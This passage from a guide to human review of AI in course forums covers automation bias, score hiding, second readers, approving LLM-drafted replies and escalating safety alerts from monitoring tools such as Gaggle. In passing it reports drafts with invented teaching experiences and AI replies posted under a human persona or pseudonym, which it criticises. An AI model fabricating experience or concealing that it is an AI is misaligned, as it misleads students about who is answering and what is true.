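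Expertise may still offer some protection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that suited them, while most of the nine used crowdworkers with little at stake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched from a correct answer to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. But both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Training reviewers simply to distrust the software could therefore make them dismiss correct flags.

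Review queues often contain the cases that are hardest for software, where its suggestions are least reliable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI had answered with low confidence. People shown the AI's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were still no less accurate than people without help. Following wrong advice does harm only if the person would otherwise have answered correctly, and people without help also found those questions difficult.

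### Judging before seeing the score

The forum can hide the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which measures like this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed.

People can also change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved across an important 25% cut-off to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. At the same rate, reviewers in the invented course would abandon correct judgements on about 39 of the 575 flagged posts. Time pressure didn't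 make these reversals more common in the experiment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a concern on the night before a deadline, when reviewers may be rushed.

A course might therefore do better not to ask reviewers to reconsider their decisions. If a reviewer dismisses a flag on a post that the software scored above 0.9, the forum could send the post to a second person instead. This would also give staff a record of both judgements.

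Some other measures try to make people think harder about the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. This reduced overreliance, but people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating. Reviewers shouldn't have to do this for 60 copies of the same scam, but it makes more sense for a personal attack or a suspected honour code breach.

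### Hiding the score and adding unflagged posts

Hiding the score altogether is simpler, but reviewers still know that the software flagged every post in their queue. The forum can hide the flag only by adding some unflagged posts to the queue.

Hiding scores only when the software is unsure may cause new errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with another group of clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful predictions. This partly restored their accuracy, but they more often failed to give a treatment the patient needed. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would probably do worse. A forum that hides scores should hide them for every post in the queue.

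Nobody seems to have tested whether mixing in unflagged posts reduces automation bias, although Beck and colleagues suggest planting known cases to see if people notice them. Ordinary unflagged posts would mainly show whether reviewers remove acceptable posts, since 60 such posts in the invented course would contain an average of only 0.13 violations. To find out what reviewers miss, staff would have to plant violations from earlier terms, with the names removed, and make sure the practice decisions didn't trigger emails to former students.

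Staff could also use these old posts to measure automation bias directly. They could label each post as flagged for half the reviewers and unflagged for the rest, then compare how often each half removed it. With only four reviewers, they would need many posts to learn much.

Reviewers may still want to know why the software flagged a post. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. But *Human-AI Complementarity* cites work on disinformation in which written explanations led people to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 people in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing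 the task alone. After the reviewer's first decision, a forum should therefore highlight the suspect phrase and name the rule, which the reviewer can check in seconds. A fluent paragraph explaining why the post is hostile would take longer to check and might persuade reviewers more than it should.

### Written reasons and second readers

Requiring a written reason may help reviewers think, but direct evidence is lacking. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work. If a forum asks for a reason only when a reviewer dismisses a flag, tired reviewers may confirm more flags. If it asks only when they remove a post, they may let more violations through. The forum should ask for an equally short reason either way, such as the relevant rule and one sentence. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group judge the suggestions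 and another make the corrections. In a course, one person could decide whether to remove the post and another could write to the student.

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, as long as the two don't make the same ones. Suppose each would wrongly remove 5% of acceptable posts, and the forum removes a post only if both agree. If their errors are independent, they would wrongly remove about one of the 495 acceptable posts, compared with 25 for a single reviewer. But if both defer to the software's score, the number could stay close to 25.

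Schroeder and colleagues found that AI suggestions changed the labels even when each quotation's label was the majority view of five people. The second reader should therefore not see the score or the first reader's decision.

Requiring agreement also lets more violations through. If each reader independently catches 80% of violations, both will catch only 64% of them, or 51 of the 80. When readers disagree about a serious post, a third person should decide. Two readers take twice as much time, so most courses should reserve the second reader for threats, personal attacks and anything that could lead to discipline. Staff could also use one for close calls. Liu and colleagues mention Venire, a tool that identifies reports on which Reddit moderators are likely to disagree.

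### Showing reviewers the conversation

A reviewer who sees only the reply "I agree" can't tell whether it supports bullying or opposes it. Suppose a student in a project group tells a classmate to leave. A student who replies "I agree" to that remark is joining in the bullying, but one who replies "I agree" to somebody's objection is defending the classmate.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, use a similar example to explain their tool for sorting online discussions. The tool scores messages, ranks discussions by risk, groups related messages and then picks from each group in turn. Each message it picks links back to the original thread. For example, the three worst messages in a discussion might be "Leave the team", "Nobody wants you on the team" and an insult about the target's accent. If the tool ranked them by score alone, a moderator with time for only two might see both messages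 about the team. Picking from different groups would show the moderator one of those and the insult about the accent.

When moderators could read 60 messages from 20 discussions, grouping helped only slightly, with 58 harmful messages among those selected, compared with 55 when the tool selected by score. Grouping had a larger effect on reading time, cutting the typical review time by at least 27% in a trial with human reviewers. If that carried over to the invented course, reading all 575 flagged posts would take about 21 hours instead of 29.

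Reviewers made the right decision at least 94.7% of the time and missed no more than 5.3% of risky cases. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how accurate reviewers were with the other display, so it isn't clear whether grouping affected accuracy. The trial also used set tasks rather than a live forum.

The evidence for Needle, the charting tool for Reddit threads, is weaker. Eight of the ten moderators who tried it found its highlighting of toxic comments useful, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure speed or accuracy. Six said the charts for individual branches were less helpful because most comments got few replies. Many course threads probably have the same problem. One moderator called the toxicity score a "second opinion" when they weren't sure whether to remove a comment. That use is understandable, but it could encourage automation bias.

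Reviewers need time to read context, and they need the most time when a post's wording alone doesn't show whether it breaks the rules. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026), 1,854 people compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose which more clearly broke a hate speech policy. They took about 31% longer when the two posts were equally offensive. They were especially slow when neither post contained a slur, as is usual in a course.

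AI models also reasoned for longer about the evenly matched pairs. The summaries of one model's reasoning mentioned replies and likes more often in the closest cases. Davidson suggests using the length of a model's reasoning to find hard cases for people to review. For individual decisions, though, the correlation between reasoning length and the time people took was only 0.15 to 0.19, which is too weak to use for deciding which students' posts get a careful reading.

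For most course forums, reviewers need to see little more than the post, the message it answers, the thread title and the assignment prompt, with the full thread one click away. The post's author's earlier violations should appear only after the reviewer has judged the post, because they could make an innocent remark look like a violation. They may still affect what to do if the post does break the rules.

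### When one side has more power

A dispute between a student and an instructor is awkward for the reviewer, especially if the reviewer is a teaching assistant who works for that instructor. The instructor can also cite the syllabus, use technical language and warn of consequences for the student's grade.

The closest evidence comes from disputes between customers and businesses. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to make 70 judgements each about which side seemed more reasonable in real complaints from a Chinese review site. The researchers had edited some of the statements, for example by adding a claim about the platform's rules or a vague threat.

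Without AI advice, five kinds of edit moved people towards the business: rule claims, threats, offers of compensation, technical language and extra length. Adding offers or requests for compensation had one of the larger effects, raising the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points. Rule claims, threats and mentions of compensation moved people towards the business even when the researchers added them to the customer's statement. Participants said a business offering compensation seemed sincere, while a customer asking for a discount seemed opportunistic.

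Some of these shifts may have been reasonable, since an offer of compensation is a fair reason to think better of a business. The researchers also tested ten kinds of edit, and only the results for threats and compensation would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Still, it is hard to justify siding with the business just because the customer mentioned a rule.

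Half the participants also saw advice labelled as AI-generated, though the researchers had written it from human moderators' reasons. This advice reduced the effects of threats, compensation, technical language and length. But it made people defer more to rule claims and begin to trust statements with links, even though the links led nowhere. One participant assumed that the AI had verified them. Advice that explained what was wrong with one side's case moved people towards the customer, while advice that only gave reasons in favour of a side had no clear effect.

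Nobody has shown that these results carry over to courses, but they suggest some simple precautions. Someone outside the course's chain of command should decide disputes that involve an instructor. The forum can replace names and roles with "Person A" and "Person B" for the first reading, although the content will often reveal which one is the instructor. The reviewer should check any rule that either side cites against the syllabus, and write down the weakest point in each side's case before deciding.

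Courses should also be careful about what their training treats as abuse. Besides the message accusing moderators of abusing their position, Open SU has an exercise in which a student calls a moderator an "interfering busy body". Open SU again recommends removing the message and involving staff or other moderators. A message like that may well break the rules, but someone other than the moderator it criticises should decide.

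### Fatigue and distress

Reading hostile posts can upset reviewers even in a short session. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether softening the text would help. Eighty people, divided into four groups, each moderated 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments. A second saw them with the targeted group's name covered, and a third saw offensive phrases reworded. The fourth saw both changes and could click to see the original words.

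All three softened versions made the comments seem less hateful, but none measurably protected people's mood or reduced their fatigue. The average mood score, calculated as positive feelings minus negative ones, fell from 12.0 to about 2 among people who saw the original comments. In the other groups it fell from between 10 and 11 to between −0.3 and 2.7. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 75% to 80%. People who saw reworded comments took about 26 minutes, compared with 18 for those who saw the originals.

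Still, three-quarters of the participants asked about the softened text agreed it protected their wellbeing, and some said it gave them time to prepare before seeing the original. The trial had only 80 people and one session each, so it could have missed a modest benefit or one that builds up over months. A course could reasonably offer softened text as an option. But because it made hateful comments seem milder, reviewers should read the original before deciding how serious a post is or whether to escalate it.

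Breaks with pleasant images or videos don't reliably help reviewers. Park and colleagues cite one study in which positive videos helped people labelling footage of car accidents, and another in which cute and relaxing images didn't help people moderating abusive text.

Course reviewers will usually see much less hate than these participants did, so boredom may be a more common problem. Most flagged posts in the invented course are acceptable, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 20 in a row may skim the next one. Beck and colleagues gave each person only ten tables, which they acknowledge may be too few to reveal the effects of fatigue. Until there is better evidence, short shifts are a sensible precaution.

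Open SU advises its moderators to limit when and how long they work, turn off notifications at night, take breaks, and talk to colleagues or staff if something worries them. It also asks them to say when they can't moderate so that staff can arrange cover. This is good advice, but student volunteers can follow it only if someone else is available. Before term starts, a course should name a backup for each shift and someone reviewers can call after reading a disturbing post. Reviewers should also be able to pass on a case that is too close to their own experience without explaining why.

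## Reviewing AI-written replies before students see them

Some courses have a language model draft forum replies, and a person decides whether students should see them. Reviewers can be stricter with these drafts than with student posts, because rejecting a draft doesn't remove anything a student wrote. Approving a bad draft can do more harm than leaving up a classmate's mistake, since students may assume that the course endorses the reply.

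### Why a forum leaves time for review

Students expect an answer within seconds in a live chat, but in a forum they usually expect to wait for a classmate or instructor to reply. Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025) argue in *Oversight in Action* that this makes forums a good place for a person to check AI-written answers. They add that instant help can tempt students to ask before they have thought about the problem.

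People can review AI-written replies in live chat if they are paid to be on call, but few university courses could keep a tutor on call all evening. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Tutors were on call during lessons and checked every message drafted by a model called LearnLM. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. In a small simulation after the trial, supervised chats took longer than chats the tutors wrote themselves (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but tutors could handle more of them at once (3.5 against 2.3).

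A forum can also publish the AI's answer at once and have someone check it later. The calculus class in *AI Meets Mathematics Education* did this. Each AI reply had a label, and the instructor checked it within 24 hours. The instructor left 26.3% of the replies as they were, added a comment to 27.6%, edited 1.4% and deleted 44.7%. Most of the deleted replies contained no factual error but were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student meant to ask.

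Nearly 70% of the students surveyed said the immediate answers saved them time. But 39% trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them, and a student could have relied on a reply for most of a day before the instructor deleted it. Reviewing replies before students see them avoids this, but students who post on Sunday night wait longer for an answer.

### How FaciHub chose posts and drafted replies

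The most detailed evidence on approving forum replies in advance comes from *Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* (Xiao, 2026). The paper covers a five-week Chinese MOOC in late 2025, in which 606 people, mostly working teachers, discussed using AI in class. A system called FaciHub drafted replies to some of their posts and sent every draft to a human facilitator. Staff in this kind of MOOC deliberately stay in the background, so discussions can remain shallow if nobody asks a follow-up question.

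FaciHub followed the same steps each day:

1. The software mapped the previous two days of activity, linking people to the posts and comments they had written, answered or liked.
2. It ranked posts and comments by *closeness centrality*, which is higher for items that are fewer steps away from everything else on the map. It selected the top 5%, plus any learner's reply to one of its own comments.
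3. A language model, Kimi K2, read each selected item with its thread, chose a role and wrote a reply.
4. A facilitator saw the draft beside the post, the thread and the role, and either approved or rejected it.

In the "Guide" role, the model drafted follow-up questions about short or general posts. In the "Amplifier" role, it drafted praise for detailed accounts of teaching and invited others to respond. Two more roles, for comforting anxious learners and questioning one-sided claims, produced only seven of the first 625 drafts, and the researchers dropped both roles after two weeks.

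Choosing posts by centrality puts replies where many people are likely to see them, but it would work poorly in a homework forum. An unanswered question has few connections, so it would probably rank low, even though its author may need a reply most.

### What the facilitators approved and rejected

The facilitators and researchers refined these criteria during the first two weeks:

| What to check | Approve a reply that | Reject a reply that |
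|---|---|---|
| Role and task | Keeps to its role and the course context, in a professional tone, as one teacher to another | Uses an unrelated identity, the wrong tone or too many emojis, or strays from the course |
| Fit with the conversation | Takes up the particular ideas in the comment and is clear about whom it addresses | Looks templated, ignores the comment, answers the wrong person or confuses who said what |
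| Plausibility | Invents no personal details or experiences, and presents any examples as hypothetical | Contains made-up facts or experiences, or contradicts the comment or the course setting |

In weeks 1–2, facilitators approved 446 of 625 drafts (71.4%). The approval rate was 46.9% on the first day and mostly between 65% and 88% after that. In weeks 3–5, they approved 500 of 642 (77.9%). Some of the early rejected drafts used unnatural Chinese or too many emojis. Others were templated or credited an idea to the wrong person in a long thread. Others included made-up teaching experiences or student reactions.

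The researchers rewrote the prompt whenever facilitators noticed a recurring fault, which probably improved the drafts. But they also revised the criteria during this period, so part of the rise in approvals could be due to a change in what facilitators would accept.

The rule against invented experience also conflicted with the prompt, which told the model to write as Li Rui, a college English teacher who graded essays with AI and worried that students were copying its answers. One of the sample replies that Xiao presents as representative describes a fictional writing class "last semester" in which a quiet girl said an AI-written essay lacked the guilt she had felt when her grandmother was sick. Xiao doesn't say whether a facilitator approved this reply, but it fails the third test in the table. If a course wants reviewers to reject invented experience, its prompt shouldn't give the model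 a fictional biography.

The list lacks several checks because FaciHub was used in a discussion among professionals. In an ordinary course, a reviewer should also ask whether the draft gives away a graded answer and whether its dates and rules are current. A model that draws on old forum posts could easily repeat last year's deadline.

### What happened to the discussions

In weeks 3–5, the researchers compared discussions with and without AI replies. They sorted the selected posts by time and assigned every other one to receive an AI reply. They then scored learners' comments for *social presence* (how much people come across as real members of a community) and *cognitive presence* (how much they build understanding through discussion). GPT-5.2 did most of the scoring, after its labels for 562 comments agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.80).

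The 178 learners who commented in both kinds of discussion averaged 0.76 for social presence with AI replies and 0.68 without. With AI replies, they built on one another's comments a little more and used slightly more of the language of a shared community. Cognitive presence didn't improve overall (0.76 with AI replies, 0.81 without). Some of the social gain may be automatic, because answering the AI's question continues a thread, which counts towards the score.

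The gain also came from threads started by teachers. In threads started by learners, average social presence fell from 0.83 to 0.73. The researchers used one-sided tests for improvement, so they couldn't have found this decline statistically significant.

Learners who had a direct exchange with the AI scored higher on social presence, and on some measures of more advanced thinking, than learners who only took part in the same threads. But the direct group included anyone the AI had replied to, and FaciHub selected prominent comments, so these learners may have been writing better comments anyway.

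The study alternated posts between the two sets instead of assigning them at random, though the sets were similar in time of day and centrality. Reading AI replies in one thread could also have changed how learners behaved in another. A bigger limitation for anyone deciding whether to pay for review is that no group received unreviewed replies. Facilitators kept 142 drafts off the forum in those three weeks, but without that comparison the study can't show whether doing so improved the discussions.

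### How an Auckland instructor used drafts

FaciHub's facilitators could only accept or reject a draft. Qiao and colleagues tried their system, AIDA, for six weeks in a second-year programming course with 307 students at the University of Auckland. The instructor could direct the model before it drafted a reply and edit the draft afterwards. The instructor chose when to use AIDA, and did so for 95 of the 253 posts in the study.

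The instructor gave AIDA commands by typing hashtags in a comment that the forum hid from students. "#help" listed similar past discussions and relevant course materials. "#reply" had GPT-4 write a private draft, using any of those materials the instructor selected and any extra instructions the instructor added. For a student struggling with Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, the instructor asked for a beginner's explanation that distinguished Git from the GitHub website. The instructor then edited the draft and published it.

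More than half of the 95 drafts needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits removed text. In one case, the instructor cut an unnecessary code example from the answer to a student's question about an assignment detail. The number of edits doesn't show how much text changed, and it leaves out drafts that the instructor deleted before trying again with more specific instructions.

The instructor said AIDA saved time, especially when they couldn't remember where in an assignment handout the answer was. This is one person's impression, and nobody timed the work. AIDA was less useful for questions that depended on very specific context. Picking the right items from the "#help" lists was slow and sometimes led to small errors, and some of the old discussions had never reached a proper answer. When a brief reply was enough, the instructor sometimes found it quicker to write one without AIDA.

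The instructor also used AIDA instead of a web search for some questions they couldn't answer themselves. People can't review an answer properly if they don't know whether it is right, so they should at least run the code or check the documentation before publishing it.

A course can estimate how much time drafts will save. Suppose students in the invented course ask 500 questions, and a good answer takes five minutes to write or two minutes to check. Writing every answer would take about 42 hours. If reviewers rejected 22% of the drafts, as in FaciHub's later weeks, and wrote those answers themselves, the total would be about 26 hours. If they rejected 45%, close to the share the calculus instructor deleted, it would be about 35 hours. If they rejected more than 60%, using drafts would take longer than writing every answer from scratch.

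### Deciding whether to reply at all

A reviewer who sees a fluent draft may forget to ask whether the thread needs a reply. FaciHub's criteria don't include this question, and people and language models differ on it. Besides the prediction test described earlier, *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* reports a survey in which ten social science experts and six open models read short discussion excerpts. They judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or stay out.

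Most of the experts usually chose not to intervene, and they were most confident in their judgement when they made that choice. The models chose to intervene far more often, usually to offer praise. In 36 cases, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. The most extreme disagreements were over conversations in which people were just sharing experiences, for example about gender and work. The models apparently treated a pleasant conversation as an opportunity to encourage people.

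The excerpts came from places like Wikipedia and radio debates, not courses, and contained only six comments each. The models were also well behind today's best, which may intervene less often. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that MOOC instructors also disagree about when to step in.

The Eedi tutors had to correct a similar fault. Pacing was their most common reason for changing a draft, accounting for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on.

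Before reading the draft, reviewers should decide whether the thread needs a reply. An unanswered question about Monday's homework needs one, but two students working through a proof together probably don't, and an AI comment could interrupt them.

### Approving, editing and signing

Most course forums should let reviewers edit drafts, so they don't have to throw away a good explanation over one wrong date. Editing works best when drafts are short. Eedi's chat messages were about a line long, and the typical edit changed 59 characters. The calculus instructor rarely edited the model's long explanations, because it was easier to add a comment or write a new answer. Reviewers who find themselves rewriting a draft should probably do the same.

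FaciHub's learners weren't waiting for a reply, so they lost little when a facilitator rejected a draft. A student with a homework question still needs an answer, so if a reviewer rejects the draft, the forum should put the question back in the staff's queue.

Staff must also decide whose name goes on the reply. In about three-quarters of requests for a draft, the Auckland instructor used an option that posted the answer as if from an anonymous student, hoping to encourage students to help one another. Students knew that the forum had an AI module, but not which posts came from it. Some asked the supposed classmate follow-up questions, and the instructor had to keep answering under the same pseudonym. Eedi's developers told LearnLM to pose as a tutor, called Claire in one example, and never to use the words "bot" or "AI". Pupils did know, however, that their tutors might have AI support.

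Presenting an AI-written reply as someone else's misleads students and requires the reviewer to maintain a persona as well as check the answer. A better signature would be "Drafted by AI, checked by [reviewer's name]." Students would then know whom to ask if the answer seemed wrong. Reviewers might also read more carefully with their names attached, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Using rejected drafts to improve the prompt

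Staff can identify recurring faults from the reasons reviewers record for rejections, such as "wrong question" or "gives away the answer". In the calculus class, researchers met the instructor every week and changed the system in response. Students were posting photographs of their notes, so the team added a step to convert images to text. They also sorted questions by type and wrote a separate prompt for each type, so that a student who wanted a hint would be less likely to get a full solution.

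Changing a prompt to fix one fault can cause another. If staff tell the model to be brief, for instance, it may leave out a step that beginners need. Staff should save a set of old questions, including some that the model answered well, and try each new prompt on all of them. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a reviewed-reply tool whose developers keep a benchmark of student questions for this purpose.

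### When approval becomes routine

As drafts improve, reviewers have less reason to read them closely, and the risk of automation bias grows. On that programming benchmark, most models scored at least 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for answers that educators had written under time pressure. But some of the models' answers gave away solutions or included invented information.

A high approval rate doesn't show that the approved replies were good. The Eedi trial reported five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but the tutors who later looked for errors checked only the drafts that someone had edited or rewritten. They would have missed any mistake in a draft that a tutor had approved unchanged.

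A second person should reread a sample of the approved replies, perhaps one in 20, to find such mistakes. Staff could also plant a few faulty drafts, as they might with old violations, as long as the forum blocks the planted drafts from publication. If reviewers approve a draft with an invented deadline, they are reading too quickly or have too many drafts to read.

A course might eventually let the model answer some routine questions without approval, such as where to find a handout. The course should decide this separately for each type of question, and only after a second reader has checked many answers of that type. Even if 100 answers in a row were fine, the true rate of bad answers could plausibly be nearly 4%. That rate may be tolerable for questions about handouts, but it would be too high for questions about exam rules.

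Software can do some of the checking when no person is available. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) proposes a system in which an automated check tests a draft's structure and a second language model judges whether the draft does work that students should do themselves. If no draft passes, a student who asked for help gets a standard reply or a referral to a teacher. The second model might share the blind spots of the model that wrote the draft, and according to the paper, independent raters would need to label test responses before anyone used the system in a classroom.

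## Escalating safety alerts and suspected misconduct

A student who writes "I won't be around for the final" in a homework thread may be dropping the course or thinking about suicide. A forum reviewer usually can't tell which, so the post must quickly reach someone who can find out. FutureLearn has a designated safeguarding officer for such concerns and also tells the universities that run courses on its platform to have their own policies for recording and escalating them.

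There is little public evidence of how well course forums escalate safety alerts and suspected misconduct. The closest comparisons are remote exam proctoring and software that monitors pupils' school accounts. In both, software flags something, people are supposed to review the flag, and an institution then decides what to do about a named student.

### Steps from the post to someone who can act

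When a post suggests that somebody may be in danger, a course could follow these steps:

1. The reviewer saves the post and the thread around it, and hides the post if it is a threat. A plea for help can stay up until a trained person has seen it, unless it describes a method of suicide or attracts cruel replies.
2. The reviewer phones the duty contact, a named person with authority over student safety. An email isn't enough, since it may sit unread until Monday.
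3. If the duty contact doesn't answer, the reviewer phones a named backup and then campus security. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, the reviewer calls the emergency services without waiting for any of them.
4. The duty contact confirms that they have taken over, and the reviewer logs the time. Until then, the case is still the reviewer's.
5. The duty contact decides who will speak to the student and who else needs to know, then records what happened.

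Suspected cheating needs as much care but much less speed:

| | Possible self-harm | Possible threat | Suspected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | The safeguarding or counselling lead on duty | Campus security, which brings in the staff who assess threats | The academic integrity officer |
| How fast | By phone, within 15 minutes of reading the post | By phone, at once | In writing, within two working days |
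| What to send | The post, the thread, the time and the account name | The same, plus any target, place or date mentioned | The post, the assignment, its rules on collaboration and any matching source |
| Who contacts the student | A counsellor, or someone the student already trusts | Whoever the threat assessors choose | The integrity officer |
| Who decides about family and police | The safeguarding lead | The threat assessors | Normally there is no reason to contact either |
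| Nights and weekends | A duty phone with a named backup | Campus security | The case waits for the next working day |

The times are suggestions, and a university's own safeguarding and conduct policies come first.

The alert should describe what happened without naming a culprit. School Security Leadership's *How Schools Can Identify and Respond to Online Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that a screenshot can show a post without establishing who wrote it. The reviewer should write "posted from Maria's account", not "Maria threatened a classmate". The recipient also needs the assignment prompt, because a violent line may come from a creative writing exercise. The classifier's score adds little and could bias the recipient.

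Alerts contain some of the most private things students write. According to Newsday (2025), reporters who requested records from a school district in Vancouver, Washington, received links to almost 3,500 student documents, some about suicide attempts. Anyone with a link could open them. Gaggle, the monitoring company that stored the documents, now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so school staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly. A course could avoid this trade-off by having the reviewer read the post aloud over the phone and keeping the written record behind a login.

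Software can monitor a forum overnight, but an alert does little good if the lecturer who receives it is asleep. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock outside school, but only six reported having a human review team and only two offered crisis response by their own staff. A course without a duty phone could send urgent alerts to campus security. If that isn't possible, the forum should display a clear notice that nobody reads it overnight, along with a list of crisis lines.

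The duty contact also needs phone numbers they can look up when the university's computers are down. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) describes an alert about a pupil at risk of suicide that arrived on a Friday evening while the school's student records system was down. The principal, the assistant principal and the chief of police raced to the school to get a paper copy of the parents' details. They reached the pupil's mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills.

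Safety alerts are harder to act on in open courses, because a learner may live on another continent and use a pseudonym. The duty contact may be able to do little more than send crisis line numbers for the learner's country and ask the platform for help.

### What a forum reviewer must not decide

Reviewers can dismiss "this problem set is killing me" or a quotation from the week's novel when the thread shows that the post is harmless. If the thread leaves any doubt, they should pass the post on, even if it is probably a joke, because its seriousness may depend on things that only other staff know, such as a recent bereavement or an earlier complaint.

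Reviewers also shouldn't contact a student's family or question the student to find out more. When schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle, an advocate for LGBTQ+ students reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to their family. The counselling service can write a short message with crisis numbers for reviewers to send while the duty contact takes over.

If a posted solution suggests cheating, a reviewer can hide it because it breaks a forum rule, but shouldn't decide whether the student cheated or what the penalty should be. The notice should cite the rule about solutions and leave out the word "misconduct". Reviewers also shouldn't search the student's other posts for more evidence. The integrity officer can ask for those posts if needed.

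### How Gaggle passes alerts to schools

Gaggle monitors students' school email, documents and chats for about 1,500 American school districts. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes the process:

1. Software looks for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence.
2. A company reviewer reads the item and the text around it, and dismisses false positives.
3. A second reviewer looks more closely at anything left and decides how urgent it is.
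4. Gaggle emails the school's contacts about items that can wait and phones them about urgent ones.
5. If the contacts don't respond after three attempts and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

The company says it asks for a police check in about 0.41% of incidents. It reported more than 235,000 alerts about possible suicide or violence for one year. If the same rate applied to those alerts, police would have made nearly a thousand visits. Schools can also call the police themselves, and they decide how to respond to every alert they receive.

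The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in the ten months after it began using Gaggle in November 2023. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis that Lurye (2025) describes in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. The district reported 18 incidents to the police, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). In one of the non-issues, staff questioned a student who had written "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother.

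If Gaggle followed its stated process, two of its reviewers had let through every one of those roughly 800 non-issues. No public record appears to confirm this for each alert. *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022) gives some idea of how this could happen. At the time, most of Gaggle's first-pass reviewers were contractors, paid about $10 an hour and under pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Former contractors said their training was a slideshow and an online quiz. A spokeswoman said reviewers passed on anything about which there was "any possible doubt". Gaggle may have changed its practice before Lawrence signed up.

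Company review removes most of the software's false alarms. McIntosh-Goldman (2025) reports in *Unlocking Student Safety* that Gaggle's reviewers had sent alerts for less than 3% of what the software flagged that school year. Yet in Lawrence, most of the alerts that reached schools were deemed non-issues. Company reviewers lack context that a teacher has, such as knowing that a class is writing about war. "Non-issue" also doesn't always mean that the alert was a mistake. Some alerts came from college essays about students' past struggles, and a counsellor might reasonably want to read such an essay before deciding that the student is fine.

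### The case for Gaggle in Lawrence

The district had reasons to prefer Gaggle to its old filter. The filter, which ran alongside Gaggle at first, produced 546,572 keyword matches in the weeks when Gaggle sent 188 alerts, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*. The matches were raw, while people had supposedly checked the alerts, but nobody could have read half a million matches. The superintendent said that some of the alerts had saved lives. One board member preferred to have an outside service do the searching rather than an individual staff member, and the board renewed the contract by six votes to one in July 2024.

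A spokesperson told The Lawrence Times that Gaggle had alerted the district to 31 imminent threats among more than 11 million items by April 2024 (*Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance*, 2024). The 31 were probably alerts that Gaggle put in its most urgent category, not emergencies that staff confirmed. In the first two weeks, the district briefly locked down a high school over an email that officials then decided was not a threat. In a letter published in Budington's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, the district said it had no audits of the software's effectiveness or bias.

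Many of the early problems came from the way alerts reached staff. The district put its mental health workers on the contact lists but left them out of the training day, so some began receiving alerts at night without knowing what they were. The superintendent apologised. State law also required a parent's consent before a school could evaluate a student's mental health, so staff who received a suicide alert could do little until they had spoken to the family, and nobody had properly explained this to them beforehand. A course should walk through at least one imaginary case with everyone on its contact list before switching on any alerts.

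The district let its Gaggle contract end in summer 2025 and moved to a cheaper tool, ManagedMethods. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reports that a district-level team managed the alerts during the autumn rollout and contacted schools as needed. Universities that run many courses could do the same, since a small central team will see enough cases to get good at handling them.

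### Rescues, arrests and other harms

Individual accounts like the Friday evening rescue are hard to dismiss, and not all of them come from Gaggle. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told reporters that three or four alerts arrived each month and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Families often hadn't known anything was wrong, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. But as Newsday notes, no independent study has shown that this kind of monitoring reduces suicide or violence. Gaggle uses its own criteria to count the lives it believes it has saved, and it has no comparison group.

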